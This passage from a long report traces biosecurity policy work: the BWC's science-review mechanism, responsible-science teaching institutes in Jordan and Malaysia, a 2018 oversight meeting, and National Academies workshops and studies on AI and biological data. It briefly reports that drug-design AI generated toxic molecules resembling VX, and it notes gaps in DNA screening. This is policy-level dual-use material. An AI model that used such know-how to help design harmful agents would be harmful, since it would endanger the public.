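None of the trends had produced anything outside the BWC's basic prohibition, which covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". The committee expected difficulties in carrying out the treaty, for example in national laws and in investigations of alleged attacks. It said microbial forensics, the field that grew out of the anthrax case, could help distinguish natural outbreaks from deliberate ones. The anthrax review is a reason for caution. The FBI had subpoena powers, 29 laboratories and almost nine years, and the science still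 could not identify the source with certainty. An international team investigating an uncooperative government would have a much harder job.

The committee gave treaty members an agreed account of the science and a set of ways scientists could keep them informed, rather than recommendations. It advised them to decide what they wanted scientific advice to do before choosing a mechanism for it.

### Regular science review under the treaty

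On December 6, 2010, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's small UN secretariat, circulated its *Background information on scientific and technological developments* (2010) to member states. In it, the unit described the workshop's sessions, announced a side event on December 8 and said that the full report would contribute to preparations for the Seventh Review Conference. A factual summary of the workshop's talks followed in time for a preparatory meeting in April 2011.

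The review conference in December 2011 made science a standing item at the treaty's meetings for the next few years but did not create a scientific advisory body. The workshop had clearly given delegates information, but its effect on their decision is harder to establish because other scientific organizations and several governments were also pressing for more regular review.

The International Science Council (2025), which represents scientific organizations worldwide, was still calling for a dedicated mechanism fourteen years later. It said that the treaty had relied on ad hoc panels and occasional submissions from national delegations. That arrangement favors countries with enough scientists to prepare their own assessments.

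At the Ninth Review Conference in 2022, member states decided to develop a mechanism to review science and advise them, "with a view to establishing" it, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the current design as a body open to broad participation, which is meant to give every country a voice, and a smaller committee, which is meant to do the technical work and write reports.

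As of early December 2026, the mechanism does not exist. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, describes the talks as of August. Delegates had provisionally agreed on about 90 percent of the working group's whole draft report, which also covers verification and several other subjects. On science, they still disagreed about whether the experts should report every year or only to the review conferences held every five years. They also had not settled how to choose experts fairly across regions, or what should happen if an expert concealed a conflict of interest. Any delegation can block the text, and the agreed paragraphs bind nobody until delegates adopt the whole report.

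The disagreement over reporting is partly about what the advice is for, a question the Beijing committee had wanted governments to answer first. With annual reports, governments could learn about a new technique while they still had time to respond. A report every five years would be more like the background papers they already receive. The working group's last scheduled session runs from December 7 to 11, 2026, and the Tenth Review Conference is due in 2027. The group's chair has warned that some measures might have to wait until 2032 unless the 2027 conference can put them into effect immediately.

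## Teaching, research oversight and AI: the work since 2012

The 2006 committee wanted scientists everywhere to share a culture of responsibility, which would require people to teach it. To train them, the National Academies ran a course of about a week for university faculty in Aqaba, Jordan, in September 2012, and another in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, in August 2013. The US State Department paid for both.

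Connell worked on the project from the planning stage and co-wrote the National Research Council's *Research in the Life Sciences with Dual Use Potential* (2011), which set out the plan for the courses. In Jordan she was on the teaching staff, and she and two colleagues opened the first day by describing their careers in science. Her Bibliotheca Alexandrina biography also lists the Malaysian course among her work.

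### How the institutes taught responsible science

The organizers called the courses institutes and modeled them on summer institutes that the National Academies already ran for American biology teachers. According to the National Research Council report on the first institute, 56 people applied and 28 attended. Half came from Egypt and the rest from Algeria, Jordan, Libya and Yemen. They spent the mornings on research ethics and teaching methods. In the afternoons and evenings they worked in small groups, designing lessons to use at home.

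The facilitators taught "backward design", in which a teacher first decides what students should be able to do, then writes the test, then plans the lesson. They used real cases more than lectures. These included Andrew Wakefield's discredited 1998 paper linking a childhood vaccine to autism and the dispute over whether journals should publish research on how a bird flu virus could be altered to spread among mammals. Participants debated the cases, acted out roles and voted on questions with handheld clickers.

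Dual-use research took up only a small part of the week because the organizers had decided, at a planning meeting in Trieste in 2011, to teach it as one element of responsible conduct, alongside topics such as authorship and the treatment of laboratory animals. They thought a broader course would survive longer, and they knew that faculty in some countries avoid anything connected with "security". This was probably the only way to get the subject into many universities.

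### What the evaluation could and could not measure

Twenty-six of the 28 participants answered a survey three weeks after the Jordan institute. The National Academies' *Evaluation, Insights, and Realities* reports that more than 80 percent rated the sessions excellent or very good and that 81 percent said they would definitely be interested in another. The complaints were mostly about long days and a crowded program, though one person wrote that dual-use issues were "delinquent", presumably meaning neglected.

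These ratings show that people valued the week but don't measure what they learned. The committee's tests before and after the week gave ambiguous results, partly because participants understood the English technical terms differently. Arabic, for example, has one word for both "search" and "research". Several participants said that their students define research as looking something up on Google and see nothing wrong with pasting the result into an essay.

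The participants' work back home is better evidence. The National Research Council awarded eight grants of $1,500 for local teaching. At Ain Shams University in Egypt, one grantee ran a two-day campaign on research ethics that reached 340 medical students. In Yemen, a team trained 24 university teachers and laboratory trainers in mentoring. However, only one of the eight funded projects, a one-day workshop for 26 researchers and doctoral students in Algeria, listed dual-use research among its topics. The others covered useful subjects such as plagiarism, authorship and laboratory safety, which suggests that most participants passed on the general ethics but not the biosecurity.

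The committee's plausible explanation was that many scientists in the region lacked basic equipment, reliable internet connections and access to journals, so they could not do the kind of research that raises dual-use concerns. The committee also came to doubt the term "dual use", because it suggests a sharp division between good and bad, and thought "multiple uses" might be better. It conceded that institutes for a few people from each country would by themselves have "minuscule impact" on national problems.

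The Malaysian institute, for faculty and students from Malaysia, India and Pakistan, used some of these lessons. Bibliotheca Alexandrina's *Educational Institute on Responsible Science* lists the same three themes as in Jordan. But *Engaging Actively with Issues in the Responsible Conduct of Science* (Clements, Connell and colleagues, 2013) explains that the organizers used fewer cases, concentrating on the bird flu dispute and a South Korean stem cell scandal. One evening they showed the film *Contagion*, and participants then played health agencies, the media and the public, and told one another what each had needed during the outbreak. The article has no survey or test results from Malaysia, so it is not clear whether the changes helped.

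Clements and colleagues wanted American universities to adopt the approach. Many US students meet their ethics requirement through online tutorials, and in one survey of 1,135 undergraduates who had done summer research, "learning ethical conduct" came last among 20 possible benefits. It is fair to cite this article as Connell's view, though she wrote it with 11 co-authors and it concerns teaching methods rather than what the rules on research should be.

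### The 2018 meeting on oversight in Zagreb

Education works only if scientists have somewhere to take their concerns. In June 2018, more than 70 people from 30 countries met in Zagreb, Croatia, to compare how governments, funders and universities oversee dual-use research. *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (Revill, Husbands and Bowman, 2018) contains the proceedings.

The front pages of the proceedings list Connell only as a member of the Board on Life Sciences. She was not on the planning committee, and the agenda lists no plenary talk by her, but she chaired one of the three discussion groups in all three of its sessions. On the second day her group discussed governance at the national level. A chair can influence what a group discusses, but the proceedings mostly attribute comments to "a participant" or "some participants", so readers can't tell which points, if any,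 were Connell's.

Participants generally agreed that no single system would suit every country. Many wanted each country and research institution to have a "home" for dual-use questions, so that a worried scientist would know whom to ask. There was also support for checks at several stages, from the first idea for an experiment to publication, because any one could fail.

Countries differed on who should oversee research. Some rely on law. In Denmark, laboratories need a license to work with controlled materials and must assess whether they hold dual-use technology, and violations can lead to fines or prison. Elsewhere, scientists do more of the oversight themselves, through codes of conduct and professional societies. Countries also disagreed about whether to handle biosecurity together with biosafety, the prevention of accidents. This is partly because French, German, Russian, Spanish and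 Chinese either use one word for both or have no separate word for biosecurity.

Participants had mixed views of the American policy of the time, which listed 15 agents. One participant said it had made researchers take the issue more seriously, and another had evidence that some institutions were reviewing work beyond the list. Others pointed out that a university with none of the listed agents might have no review body at all. Many supported, in principle, asking grant applicants to assess the risk of misuse, but some feared that busy scientists would hand the form to an assistant.

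Several participants thought that review by journals comes too late. Editors had flagged very few papers, and those were eventually published, sometimes after revision. By one estimate, the Public Library of Science journals received about 1,000 papers a week, at least a fifth of which were already online as preprints. Editors cannot withhold what is already public, which is a strong objection to relying on them. Earlier checks by funders and universities avoid that problem but may miss privately funded research. Participants disagreed about how serious that gap was, since some companies had adopted voluntary controls.

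### Two workshops on AI and biological data

By 2022 Connell was on the staff of the National Academies, which list her among the staff for two online workshops on artificial intelligence and biological data, held on November 15, 2022, and February 9, 2023. The State Department again sponsored the work, and the participants were scientists from the United States, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

Connell and three others prepared the National Academies' *Engaging Scientists to Prevent Harmful Exploitation of Advanced Data Analytics* (2023), the short proceedings of both meetings. The safeguards in it came from speakers and participants and are not recommendations of the National Academies.

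Participants did the same main exercise for life sciences research, medicine, and biometrics (identifying people by features such as the face or iris). After a speaker introduced the area, small groups received a hypothetical scenario. They listed what the technology in it could do for people, then how someone might exploit it, and then what might reduce the risk. The exercise worked well for producing possibilities, including some that participants knew were not yet feasible, but it was not designed to estimate their likelihood.

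Sean Ekins of Collaboration Pharmaceuticals gave the most concrete example. His company uses AI to design drugs, and he and his colleagues tested whether the same software could design poisons. In less than 24 hours it generated more than 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including a few similar to the nerve agent VX. The experiment showed how easy the design step had become, but nobody made any of the chemicals, so it did not test the remaining steps.

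Participants raised four main kinds of safeguard:

- **Training.** Several participants wanted researchers who combine AI with biological data to learn how others could misuse their work. Many wanted standard training for everyone involved in a project, including computer scientists.
- **Control of access or of use.** Ekins suggested waitlists for powerful tools and keeping a human involved in how they operate. Some participants thought it might be easier to control what people may do with data than to control who can get it.
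- **Data security.** The suggestions included encryption, logs that record where data came from, and artificial data that can stand in for real patients' records.
- **Rules that work across borders.** Some participants wanted policies that would apply to companies, governments and universities in many countries. Several suggested that an international coalition should study the problem and offer guidance.

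Controlling use is attractive because the same data can serve a vaccine maker and an attacker, but it requires someone to be able to see that use. A company can monitor requests to a model it runs on its own computers, but nobody can easily monitor a model that a user has downloaded. International rules have a similar weakness. Participants noted that poorer countries may lack the money and staff to enforce them.

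Much of the discussion was about privacy, biased data and facial recognition rather than biological weapons. The proceedings are therefore useful for learning how scientists from several regions saw the risks of AI at the time, but they help little in judging whether AI makes a biological attack more likely.

### The 2025 report on AI biological tools

A separate committee took up that question in 2024, after a presidential order on AI called for a study. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) examines tools trained on biological data, such as programs that predict a protein's shape, and how they might affect the design of agents that spread from person to person. The committee considered general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude only as possible future assistants for using these specialized tools. It saw no classified information and did not attempt a threat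 assessment.

The committee distinguished between designing something on a computer and making it. It judged that anyone with an AI-designed sequence for a possible pathogen would still face significant bottlenecks in making the pathogen. A single protein, such as a toxin or a therapeutic antibody, is much easier to make than a virus, which is a complex system. In its National Academies report, the committee also explained that AI might one day infer from an organism's genes how dangerous it is, but only with larger and better datasets.

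The same difference helps defense in one respect, because many medicines are single proteins. In 2020 researchers published the structure of the coronavirus's spike protein six weeks after its genetic sequence was released. The committee wrote that by 2024 software could accurately predict the structure of a similar protein in hours. A team anywhere could start designing a vaccine or antibody from the sequence alone, though it would still have to test and manufacture the product.

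The committee was less confident about safeguards. Companies that make DNA to order check each request against known dangerous sequences, but a new AI design may not resemble any of them. Its function is also hard to determine without knowing the customer's purpose. The committee called for more research on screening. It also heard that safeguards can obstruct defensive research. The developers of AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts protein structures, had blocked work on certain viruses, and vaccine researchers studying mpox waited several weeks for permission to use it.

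Parts of the report are already out of date. The committee gathered its evidence in 2024, so its judgment about how hard it is to make a virus applies to the tools of that year. General-purpose AI models have become far more capable since then, and the decision to leave them out now looks like the report's largest omission. The government has also issued a new policy on DNA screening since the committee described the 2024 rules. The distinction between a design and a working organism is still useful, but it does not show how large the gap between them is today.

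Connell has no confirmed role in the 2025 report, and her biography for the current AI study does not mention it. She left the National Academies' staff in 2024, the year the committee held its meetings, so she may have had contact with the project as a colleague.

### The study in progress

Connell is a full committee member on the next study, on preparing for new biological threats that AI and other technologies might make possible. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organization that funds vaccine development, is sponsoring it. The National Academies still listed the study as in progress in early November 2026, so there are no recommendations to assess yet.

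The committee has four tasks. It must describe the AI models and biotechnologies that could change biological risks or make existing ways of developing medicines inadequate, and find ways to use AI to speed up the development of vaccines, drugs and tests. It must recommend how to manage the risks from AI models and biological data, including how developers can prevent misuse and stop people from bypassing safeguards. It must also evaluate gaps in the oversight of "multi-use technologies", a phrase close to the one the committee for the Jordan institute had come to prefer. Unlike the remit of its 2025 predecessor, this committee's remit explicitly includes large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

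Ann Arvin, a Stanford pediatrician and virologist, chairs the committee, which has 14 other members. Six of them work outside the United States, in Britain, India, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea. Samantha Arnett investigates possible chemical, biological and nuclear misuse of AI at OpenAI. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft has led research on the weakness in DNA screening that the 2025 committee described and helped improve screening methods. Other members specialize in drug discovery, virus evolution, ethics and public health.

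Arnett and Wittmann bring knowledge that few academics have, but the committee will also advise AI developers, and both work for one. Elizabeth Cameron of Brown University, a former White House biosecurity official, is a principal investigator on a contract with CEPI, according to the National Academies roster. CEPI is sponsoring the study and is also the kind of funder the report will address. These connections give readers a reason to look closely at how demanding the final report's recommendations are for AI companies and CEPI. They don't show that the advice will be biased, and a committee without such people might know too little.

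The organizers scheduled a workshop for August 11 and 12, 2026, to inform the study. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Preparing for a Future of AI-Enabled Biology*, the workshop was meant to explore how the risks might change over the next decade, including which concerns "may be overstated". The National Academies gave the workshop's planners versions of three of the committee's four tasks, leaving out the one on recommending ways to manage risk.

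According to her roster entry, Connell has co-authored papers on AI and biosecurity. The entry does not give their titles, but those papers are the place to look for her own views on AI. The entry also lists her as a consultant to two firms, Frontiers Design Group and Nemysis Insights.

The committee's hardest problem may be that some safeguards would weaken the defenses it is supposed to strengthen. For example, a developer can leave data on dangerous viruses out of a model's training, but the 2025 committee warned that this could make the model worse at designing vaccines against them. One alternative is to give approved researchers access to a more capable version, but someone would have to decide who qualifies, and do it faster than in the mpox case, because a delay of several weeks could matter greatly in an epidemic.
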